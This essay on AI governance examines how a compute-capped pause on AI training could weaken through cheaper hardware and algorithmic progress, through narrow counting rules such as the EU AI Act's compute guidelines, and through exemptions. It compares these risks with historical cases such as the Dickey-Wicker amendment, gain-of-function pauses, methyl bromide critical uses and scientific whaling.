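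How far inference can go depends on its cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that experiments had already found, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference computation, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. Barnett sees a reassuring possibility in this kind of scaling. If dangerous results need enormous amounts of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and concludes that whether a model can do a task at all matters more than what it costs to run. His critic replied that cost still matters for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do. Both could be right about different dangers, but a cap on training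 would not protect against those that are cheap to produce.

Regulating inference directly would be much harder than regulating training. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. He rated them for large commercial services, and they are much less effective when people run a compressed model on their own machines. Ansari also points out that a count of training compute misses gains from the software around a model, which can turn a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools, a lasting memory and repeated attempts at a task.

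Developers can also build on existing models instead of starting from nothing. Whether the computation used to train those models counts towards the limit depends on the counting rules, which the next section covers.

Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites, is on Barnett's list for a different reason. A run that exceeds the cap in total is still illegal, but compliance suffers because the individual sites may be too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or have intelligence agencies look for such runs. These steps would make the controls more intrusive. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on doing this kind of training efficiently.

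Barnett also rates how hard it would be for governments to reverse these developments. He considers algorithmic progress and inference scaling almost impossible to reverse, and distributed training difficult. By contrast, Congress could restore the minimum wage to its 2009 value in one vote, although workers would not get back what they had already lost. Lowering a compute cap would not make researchers forget a method. Nor would it remove a dangerous model already trained under the old cap, since other countries could never be sure that every copy was gone.

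### A fixed line that catches too many

Drift can also make a rule broader, as it did with American welfare and disability insurance. A compute threshold can come to cover more training runs as computation gets cheaper and developers use more of it. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, an old rule of thumb for hardware, a training run of fixed size costs a thirty-second as much after ten years. A threshold that only a few rich companies could afford to cross at first would later be within reach of universities and medium-sized firms.

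Spending has changed much faster than hardware prices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a training run as large as today's largest would be one sixty-fourth the size of the largest in three years. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission would have to decide on each change, because the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

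The recommendation makes sense for the Act's purpose, because the Act defines "high impact" capabilities as those that match the capabilities of the most advanced models. As those models get bigger, a fixed threshold starts to cover ordinary models too, and their developers face duties that weren't designed for them. But if governments want a pause to prevent a particular capability from existing, the compute limit should fall as training methods improve, regardless of how large the largest runs are.

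In practice, one number might have to serve both purposes, and officials would hear strong arguments for both raising and lowering it. If the pause worked, the largest legal runs would stop growing, but hardware would keep getting cheaper unless governments also restricted chips. Each year more companies could afford a run above the cap, and each would have a reason to want it raised. They could correctly argue that the forbidden run had become cheap and ordinary by the standards of the industry's hardware. People who wanted the cap lowered would have to rely on uncertain estimates of g. A regulator hearing both arguments might leave the cap unchanged, which would look neutral but allow more capable models every month.

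### Would a pause slow the progress that undermines it?

Algorithmic progress depends on experiments that use computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) therefore raises the possibility that restricting computation also slows algorithmic progress. If so, values of g from years when computation grew rapidly would overstate how fast a cap erodes.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models of several designs, removing or swapping one improvement at a time to measure how much computation each saved. Most improvements saved less than half, and their effect was about the same at every size tested. The exception was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its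 advantage grew with scale, so developers got more out of the same invention as they used more computation. The Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of computation and, by extrapolation, 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. They attribute 88% of it, measured in logarithms, to the Transformer and to a 2022 finding about how to divide computation between a model's size and its training data. They conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

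This could change the cap calculation substantially. The improvements that did not depend on scale total about 2.6× over the eleven years, or roughly 9% a year. If a pause left only gains of that kind, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to 1.3 × 10^25 after three years, and drift would hardly matter.

There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. It extrapolates from experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP per run to 2023 runs of about 10^22. The estimates are also sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's performance improves with size, which the researchers could measure only over a limited range. They did not run experiments on data quality or count gains from reasoning. The Epoch essay takes the study seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic and gives better data at least as much credit for recent progress. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much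 growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if the gains came mainly from scale.

A cap on the size of a single run would also leave most research untouched. Even a 10^24 cap is far above everything that Gundlach and colleagues ran, and about seventy times the 2023 level to which they extrapolated. Researchers could still run any number of experiments below the cap, and they might have more chips for them, since nobody would be using thousands at a time for one giant run. But they could no longer find methods whose advantage appears only above the cap, and such methods may be important. The Epoch essay cites OpenAI researcher Alex Paino, who has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. By contrast, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) identifies innovations that raise efficiency even where computation is very scarce, and infers that progress could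 continue under hardware controls.

Companies under a cap would also have more reason to look for efficient methods, and they might use their existing models to help. The Epoch author doubts that automated research would make capabilities grow explosively, because he expects a shortage of compute to hold it back. He still sees about a 15% chance of roughly a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI does the research. That would make a 10^25 cap equivalent to 10^30.

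A pause would probably push g below its recent rate, though not to 1. How far g falls depends on whether the pause limits only the largest runs or also the total computation available for experiments. Limiting the total would slow drift more, but would also stop a lot of harmless work.

### Restricting the research itself

Barnett proposes restricting some research as well as training. His regime would cover work that raises general-purpose capabilities or improves distributed training, but not narrower uses of AI. He thinks some such restriction is likely to be necessary for governments to hold AI back for more than a few months. At g = 60 that is about right, since a cap loosens tenfold in seven months. At g = 3, with a cap well below the dangerous level, a pause could last for years without research rules, so the case for them depends heavily on which estimate of g is correct.

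Monitoring researchers is less far-fetched than it sounds. Few people can currently advance the leading edge of the field, so inspectors could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work. If a government recruited several of them for a secret programme, somebody might notice they had vanished. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and no state can easily prove that it has no secret programme. A state might also refuse inspectors access to classified research for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI systems take over the research, monitoring people will accomplish much less.

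The wording would also cause trouble, because "research that increases general-purpose capabilities" is a loose phrase, like the Sherman Act's "restraint of trade", and much more open to conversion than a number of FLOP. If the Epoch essay is right that much of the recent progress came from better data, the rule would have to cover people who filter text, write practice problems and build training exercises. That work is now a large business, and one supplier, Surge AI, has more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A ban on research into algorithms would miss this data work, but a ban broad enough to include it would cover many people who have never thought of themselves as AI researchers.

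## Redefinition: changing what a rule's words and numbers cover

Redefinition is a change in what a rule's terms or measurements cover, made by interpretation, guidance or a counting method. Suppose a transport officer in the town that bans lorries heavier than ten tonnes issues a note saying that "weight" in the bylaw means the weight of the empty vehicle. A lorry that weighs eight tonnes empty can then carry twelve tonnes of beer through the centre.

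Redefinition differs from drift because an official acts. The officer's note has a date and an author, whereas hauliers who switch to lighter lorries change the ban's effect on their own. Redefinition differs from an exemption because officials deny that the rule ever covered the conduct. A council that lets the brewery's lorries through admits that they are over the limit, so it can attach conditions and count the vehicles. After the officer's note, the lorries are treated as under the limit, and nobody has a reason to count them. In the formula from the first section, coverage (c) falls while the figures for waivers and compliance look as good as before.

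A new interpretation can also tighten a rule, as happened with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Two American restrictions on research funding show how much a rule's effect can depend on a few words.

### The embryo research ban

Every year since 1996, Congress has attached a condition called the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services. It bars the department from funding either the creation of human embryos for research or "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". It defines an embryo as an organism derived from human gametes or cells by fertilisation, cloning or other means.

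In November 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had used private money to grow stem cells from human embryos. These cells can multiply indefinitely in a dish and turn into almost any tissue, but the scientists had to destroy embryos to get them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's research agency, wanted to know whether it could fund scientists who used the cells but did not work with embryos themselves.

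Harriet Rabb, the department's general counsel, answered in January 1999 that it could. She reasoned that only an organism can be an embryo under the definition, and that stem cells are not organisms because they cannot develop into a human being, even in a womb. The ban therefore does not apply to research on them. Her opinion left the ban on deriving the cells in place.

Dozens of members of Congress objected that the cells existed only because someone had destroyed an embryo, so their use could not be separated from that destruction. But successive administrations kept Rabb's reading. From August 2001, President Bush allowed funding for work on cell lines that already existed by then, and President Obama lifted that cut-off date in 2009.

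Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth suspended the funding. He read "research" as the whole investigation, including deriving the cells, so a project that used them counted as research in which embryos were destroyed.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him in April 2011, by two votes to one. The majority found "research" ambiguous, since it can mean a long programme of work or a single project. It also reasoned that the present tense of "are destroyed" suggested a ban on projects that destroy embryos, rather than on projects that use the results of earlier destruction. Under precedents at the time, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress had also re-enacted the same words year after year, knowing that the NIH was funding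 the work. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson called the majority's reasoning "linguistic jujitsu". The appeals court ruled for the government again in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

The ban still applied to what its words most plainly describe, so a laboratory could not use federal money to derive a new cell line from an embryo or to create embryos for study. Scientists who did such work had to pay for it from other sources and keep separate accounts. Whether the ban eroded depends on its purpose. It was as strong as before if Congress wanted only to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, but much weaker if Congress wanted to keep federal money from encouraging that destruction, because grants for work on the cells give other people a reason to derive more of them.

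Congress could have ended the dispute in any year by adding a few words to the amendment, so it is hard to call the change a betrayal of the legislature. But if officials had read the amendment as covering stem cells, supporters of funding would have needed a majority to change it, whereas after Rabb's 1999 opinion, opponents of funding needed one. A reading that favours one side can last for decades in a divided legislature, even if that legislature would never have voted for it.

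An American agency would find it harder today to loosen a statute by reinterpreting it. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. That would limit a regulator who wanted to loosen an AI pause by interpretation, and equally one who wanted to extend the pause to a training method its drafters had not foreseen.

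### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger trait. By 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. After several accidents with dangerous pathogens in federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for some of this work on 17 October 2014. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. The administration asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

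The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to press accounts from the end of the pause. Counted by project, the share released (w) was 48%. The pause allowed exceptions for work that the head of a funding agency found urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. MERS had been discovered in 2012, and ordinary mice do not catch it, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines in mice had to adapt the mouse or the virus.

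That count leaves out work that officials judged outside the pause. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that passed part of its grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether the pause covered its planned experiments, which would put surface proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a related bat virus. EcoHealth replied that nobody had shown the parent virus to infect people and that similar hybrids had proved less harmful than SARS. The NIH agreed that the pause did not apply, on condition that the scientists stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times better than its parent.

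Some hybrids later did grow faster in mice carrying a human receptor. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The NIH also said these viruses were too genetically distant from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The 2016 reasoning matters here because the rule depended on what scientists could anticipate, and the people who knew most about the experiment wanted to do it.

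In December 2017 the government ended the pause and replaced it with a review framework. Funding agencies were to send the department any proposal likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". To qualify, the pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The department reviewed only three projects in the framework's first years. Critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright argued that the agencies read the definition so narrowly that they failed to refer work that plainly met it. NIH leaders answered that the bat virus experiments did not meet the definition. In 2023 the government's own biosecurity advisers recommended broadening it.

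Much of the public quarrel came from people using "gain-of-function" in two senses. In May 2024, a House subcommittee asked Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's deputy director, whether the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He answered, "It depends on your definition", and said it had in the generic sense but not in the regulatory sense.

A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was ready. The order's new definition covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant societal consequences and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as a wider range of hosts or resistance to treatment. Within weeks, the NIH asked its grant holders which of their projects met the definition.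 In July, the press reported that dozens of grants had been suspended, including some for tuberculosis work that few people had previously considered gain-of-function research. The White House missed its own deadline of early September 2025 for the replacement policy.

The 2017 framework and the 2025 order were new texts, so they are cases of displacement. Redefinition happened in decisions about individual grants, and it went in both directions. Officials had found that few projects met the old definition, and the same kind of official now had to find projects that met the new one.

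### Which operations count

A limit of 10^26 FLOP contains no word as loose as "research" or "anticipated", but someone still has to decide which operations count towards it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that a compute threshold depends on settling this first. The decision matters more each year because developers now do much more than pre-training. They use models to write synthetic data for later training. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the better attempts. And they fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

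The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official account of which computation to count. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. To decide whether a model crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, it uses a wider, cumulative count that generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

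The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, failed experiments, tests of the finished model, and the training of a separate reward model that scores attempts. It also leaves out the training of the stronger "parent" model in distillation.

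The table applies both counts to an invented project under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the limit appears as 10.

| Stage | Computation | Weight updates only | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, the model's attempts | 1.8 | – | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
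| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training a parent model for distillation | 8.0 | – | – |
| Failed experiments | 4.0 | – | – |
| Total | 23.2 | 6.9 | 11.2 |

For the same computing work, the project uses 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the narrow count, which is legal and well under the limit, and 1.12 × 10^26 on the cumulative count, which a pause would forbid. A rule that counted everything would put the project at more than twice the limit.

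The developer could also lower the cumulative figure to 8.7 without changing the model, by publishing its synthetic data so that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. The Commission excludes public data because a developer who finds text online often cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The exclusion does little harm under a reporting duty and may even encourage openness, but under a ban it would give a company just over the limit an easy way to get below it.

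Providers also have room in how they estimate, because they may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company that honestly estimated 9.0 for this project would be within the margin, because the true 11.2 is 24% higher. Under a pause, developers would look for the method that gave the lowest defensible number, so a regulator would need a stricter margin or a rule that treats estimates near the limit as over it.

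California uses yet another count. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, the 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This covers reinforcement learning more clearly than a list of general principles would, but the summary doesn't mention synthetic data. If making the data is part of "the original training run", the invented project totals 11.2 × 10^25 and the law applies. Otherwise it totals 8.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

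An interpreter can also change such thresholds substantially with little political difficulty. The AI Act never states how much computation makes a model "general-purpose". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines, published a few months later, set the figure at 10^23. The Commission explained that some of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which did not represent the models the Act was meant for. That reason is sensible, and no restriction weakened because the lower figure never took effect. Still, the tenfold change needed no vote in Parliament, and it equals about two years of drift at g = 3.

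The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it may amend or withdraw them. It expects the list of excluded computation to change as the technology does. A pause would need the same flexibility, because a fixed counting rule would miss new training methods. A government could limit the risk of such changes weakening the pause by writing the main principle into the law itself. For example, the law could count all computation that raised the model's capabilities unless it specifically excludes it.

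### When a modified model is a new one

A cumulative count needs a starting point, and developers usually build on earlier models. Suppose a company has trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP under a 10^26 cap. Every further round of reinforcement learning brings the total closer to the limit. If the company could call the next version a new model, the count would restart from zero.

The Commission has closed that route for the original developer. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later work on it by the provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release.

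The rule is more lenient for other companies. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or how risky it is. The European Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model above the 10^25 line. The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently meet the test, and in its *General FAQ* it presents this as support for innovation.

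The Commission designed the one-third rule to allocate duties, not to limit training. The rule would weaken a pause if the drafters borrowed it to decide when a new training run had begun. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below a 10^26 cap, and add 2.7 × 10^25, which is 30% of the original, for a total of 1.17 × 10^26. If two more companies each added 30% to the model they received, the total would be 1.98 × 10^26, almost twice the cap, and none of the three would have started a new run under the rule.

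The Commission's cumulative count already offers a better starting point, because it includes the computation behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. Ansari, following Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways around thresholds: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model after training it, and relying on heavy inference. Counting the computation behind inherited weights makes the first three much less useful for avoiding a threshold. Developers could still rely on heavy inference. They could also use distillation, since the student model starts with new weights and the Commission does not count the parent's training.

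A pause could count the parent's training as well, but this could put many harmless models over the limit. One model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the pause might have been used to train thousands of small ones, and each would exceed the limit from the start. Public text also contains a lot of writing by strong models, so almost any new model has been trained partly on their output. Drafters would have to choose between leaving a gap that developers can exploit and restricting models nobody is worried about.

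### Capabilities work and safety work

Some proposals limit how companies use their chips instead of the size of a single run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computation, sort it by purpose and publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check the figures. A government that wanted to slow AI development could then limit the share that goes into making models more capable. The scheme needs no compute threshold, but it requires a definition that separates capabilities work from other research.

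Dean and Larsen define capabilities computation broadly, as any computation that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. All research counts as capabilities work unless its side effects on capabilities are minimal. They separately list serving customers, running classifiers against misuse, and idle computing capacity.

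In one example disclosure, 64% of a company's computation goes to capabilities research and 4% to non-capabilities research. Another 2% serves customers but produces material that the company later trains on, so it feeds back into capabilities. In an example with pacing, the capabilities share is 20%.

They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. Their wording leaves unclear how to classify a project that improves capabilities slightly. Its positive effect would make it capabilities work, but that effect might also be minimal, which would make it non-capabilities work. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities computation to greatly advance capabilities.

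That is right about single projects, but small relabellings can add up. Suppose a company has a limit of 20% and over time relabels five percentage points' worth of capabilities work as non-capabilities research. It would be spending 25% on capabilities, a quarter more than it reports. Each relabelling might be a fair judgement call, as Rabb's opinion arguably was, but together they would still have loosened the limit.

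The default they choose does make this harder. In the embryo case, officials could treat work as outside the ban when the text did not clearly reach it. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, doubtful work falls inside the restricted category, and a company gains nothing by pointing out that a capabilities project is also good for safety. (Carve-outs for safety work in the companies' own pauses are a matter for the next section.)

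Their proposal would also have each disclosure describe a number of non-capabilities projects, for example thirty, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they used, so that outsiders could check them. A sample of thirty would include at least one misplaced project about 96% of the time if a tenth of the computation in that category belonged to capabilities work, and 79% of the time if a twentieth did. These figures assume that readers can recognise a misplaced project from its description, which is doubtful when the company that misplaced it writes the description. Comparing samples over several years might reveal more, because a category that slowly widens should start to include new kinds of project.

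AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) avoids relying on a definition of safety research where it can. It includes a proposal that companies spend a minimum share of their computation on safety research, which would require a regulator to recognise such research. The group expects this to be very difficult, because the companies know far more than the regulator and most research probably mixes safety and capabilities. It suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results instead. A company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor.

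An auditor can check whether something has been published much more easily than whether it is safety research. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful, so the group would let auditors approve some redactions. It would also start with a floor of about 5% of computation, low enough to do little damage if all of it went into capabilities, and raise the floor only if the arrangement worked. Any capabilities result that slipped through would reach every developer at once, including those in countries that had not agreed to slow down. This drawback of publication matters more for a pause than for the group's own plan.

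## Exemptions: exceptions written into a rule or added to it

An exemption like the one for the brewery's lorries weakens a ban by raising w, the share of covered activity that is exempt. Lawmakers may add the exemption later, which is called layering, or people may gradually move into an exception that was there from the start, which is called drift.

That share can go down as well. In 2005 a treaty exemption for the fumigant methyl bromide let through more than a third of the former American use, and by 2017 it let through none. An exemption for scientific whaling, by contrast, survived more than thirty years of protest. The two differed in who decided, who had to prove a need, whether the permission expired and whether users had a substitute. The EU's emergency exemption for banned insecticides falls somewhere between them. (All three work through approvals that somebody has to issue,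 so they border on the case-by-case permits of the next section.)

### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

Farmers used methyl bromide gas to clear soil of worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries or tomatoes. The gas also destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. A 1992 amendment added it to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. Developed countries had to end production and imports by 1 January 2005, and developing countries had ten more years.

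The treaty's members set the 2005 date through an unusual procedure called an "adjustment", which lets them tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list. They first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1995 the members used this procedure to set a 2010 end date for methyl bromide in developed countries, and in 1997 they used it again to bring the date forward to 2005.

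An AI treaty could copy the procedure to lower a compute cap, which would matter a great deal if the cap has to fall by a factor of 27 or more in three years to keep its effect. The procedure would remove most of the points at which countries can veto an update and let a fixed cap weaken. But adjustments work only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower its training limit quickly but would need an amendment to cover inference.

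The treaty's members settled the terms of the exemption for "critical uses" in 1997, well before anyone could use it. A use is critical if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The country requesting the exemption must also show that it is reducing the use and the resulting emissions, that existing stocks are too small to meet the need, and that it is working to develop and approve alternatives. In the United States, growers applied to the government, which nominated a tonnage for each crop. An international committee of specialists reviewed the nomination, and the treaty's members decided on it at their annual meeting. Approval normally covered one year.

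The table gives the amounts they approved for the United States, which received more than half of the first year's total for all developed countries.

| Year | Tonnes approved | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,023 | 4% |
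| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

In 2004, the schedule allowed the United States 30% of its 1991 consumption. The amount approved for 2005, the first year of the ban, was higher than that, although the members held new production and imports to 30% and told the United States to take the rest from stocks. An observer in 2005 could reasonably have called the ban a sham, but the approved amount fell every year after that, and by 2016 it covered only Californian strawberries and dry-cured ham.

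The procedure probably wasn't the only cause. Other fumigants improved, growers learned to use less gas under tighter plastic sheeting, and the price rose as supply shrank. But because each approval lapsed, growers had to show repeatedly that the newer methods didn't meet their needs, and the committee could compare their claims with results from countries that had already switched.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to hold the American government to the terms, because officials were allowing new production while companies still held large stocks. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the suit, ruling that decisions made at the members' meetings, unlike the treaty itself, were not law that American judges could enforce.

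The same treaty contains an exemption that did not shrink. Countries may use methyl bromide without limit against quarantine pests and to treat goods shortly before export. Each country decides what counts as quarantine, and nobody approves the tonnage in advance. Worldwide use under this exemption has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year. The treaty's experts have estimated that available alternatives could replace about a third of it, and the EU has managed without it since 2010. Countries also differ on which of the two exemptions covers a given use. American nurseries have fumigated soil for strawberry plants as a quarantine measure, while Australia and Canada had to nominate the same kind of use as critical and defend it before the committee.

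### Emergency authorisations for neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that seed companies can coat onto seeds, so that the growing plant carries the poison in its tissues. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 to protect bees, and banned all outdoor use of those three in 2018. However, Article 53 of the EU's pesticide regulation lets a member state authorise a product for up to 120 days if its crops face a danger that "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means".

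Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. Sugar beet was the main crop, and others included rapeseed, maize and sunflower. The 120-day limit on each authorisation did little to stop repeats, because 120 days covers a whole sowing season and a government could issue a fresh authorisation every spring.

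The governments had plausible reasons for these exemptions. Aphids infect beet with a disease called virus yellows, which destroyed more than a quarter of the French crop in 2020. Growers also harvest beet before it flowers, so bees have little reason to visit it. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, reviewed 17 authorisations that 11 countries had granted for beet in 2020. It found all 17 justified, because growers had either no alternative or so few that pests might become resistant to them. Opponents answered that the chemicals persist in soil and reach later crops and wild flowers, which bees do visit.

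The Commission can stop a government from repeating an authorisation but has seldom done so. In February 2020 it barred Lithuania and Romania from renewing some of theirs after the food safety authority reviewed them and found them unjustified.

A Belgian case went much further. Campaigners and a beekeeper challenged Belgium's authorisations of coated seeds, and the Belgian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what Article 53 allows. In January 2023 the Court ruled (Case C-162/21) that a member state cannot use the emergency procedure to allow treated seeds that the EU has expressly banned. It pointed out that the legislators had put health and the environment ahead of crop yields. Within days France dropped its plan to authorise coated beet seed for a third year. The Court didn't weigh how bad the aphids were in a given year, and it left the emergency procedure in place for other pesticides.

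In 2021 the government of Britain, which had left the EU, authorised a neonicotinoid for beet on condition that a forecast put virus infection at 9% of the crop or more. The forecast was slightly lower, so farmers could not use the product that year. But they used it in the next three years, and in January 2025 the government refused to authorise it again.

### Scientific whaling

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, but Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The convention's Scientific Committee could review permits but not refuse them. The article also calls for processing the carcasses, and Japan sold the meat.

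Australia later argued in court that Japan killed about 840 whales for research in the 31 years before the moratorium. In its first Antarctic research programme, from 1987 to 2005, Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Article VIII had not changed, but the moratorium had stopped commercial whaling, and the whaling fleet began using the research exemption instead. This is closer to drift than to layering, and it would have been hard to foresee because the exemption's past use made it look harmless.

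Japan argued that it needed the data to show whether commercial catches could be sustainable, and that some facts, such as a whale's age, were hard to learn from a living animal. Its second Antarctic programme aimed to take 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against the programme in March 2014 by twelve votes to four.

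The Court held that a government's own view does not settle whether its whaling is for science. It asked whether the programme's design and execution were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. It found that Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods, had not properly explained its sample sizes, and had kept the programme unchanged despite catching far fewer whales than planned. The programme had produced two peer-reviewed papers, based on a total of nine whales.

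Japan ended that programme. For the 2015/16 season it began a new one with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and it excluded disputes over marine life from the cases it would accept before the Court. In 2019 it left the convention, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its quota for 2020 was roughly 380 whales, against some 640 a year under its last research programmes, so its open exit spared whales, at least at first. (Norway had never needed the exemption. It had objected to the moratorium in time, and the convention does not bind a country to a decision it objects to.)

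### Why some exemptions shrink

| | Critical uses of methyl bromide | Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Neonicotinoid emergencies | Scientific whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | All treaty members, after expert review | Each country | Each member state, though the Commission can object | Each government for its own nationals |
| Who must prove need? | The country that asks | Nobody, to outsiders | Growers, to their own ministry | Nobody, until the 2014 judgment |
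| Does it expire? | Usually after a year | No | After 120 days, but governments can repeat it | No |
| Are amounts public? | Yes, in advance | Yes, as totals afterwards | The authorisations are, quantities much less so | Yes, whale by whale |
| Do substitutes exist? | Increasingly | For about a third of the use | Disputed | For much of the research |

Publication alone achieved little, since Japan reported its catches and kept whaling. Expiry didn't reliably help either, because the European authorisations lapsed after four months and were granted again the next spring. Quarantine use of methyl bromide stayed flat even though good substitutes were available. Only the critical-use exemption was controlled from the start by people outside the users' own government. The other two exemptions that eventually shrank did so after an international court intervened.

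This is suggestive, but four exemptions are too few to show which feature matters most. The critical-use procedure had nearly every safeguard, and it dealt with a product that chemical companies were keen to replace. If no good alternative fumigant had been found, the treaty's members might have kept approving thousands of tonnes of the old one each year.

### What a pause on AI training might leave out

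The AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research. Under a pause, people would probably ask for similar exemptions, as well as exemptions for narrow models and for the continued use of existing models.

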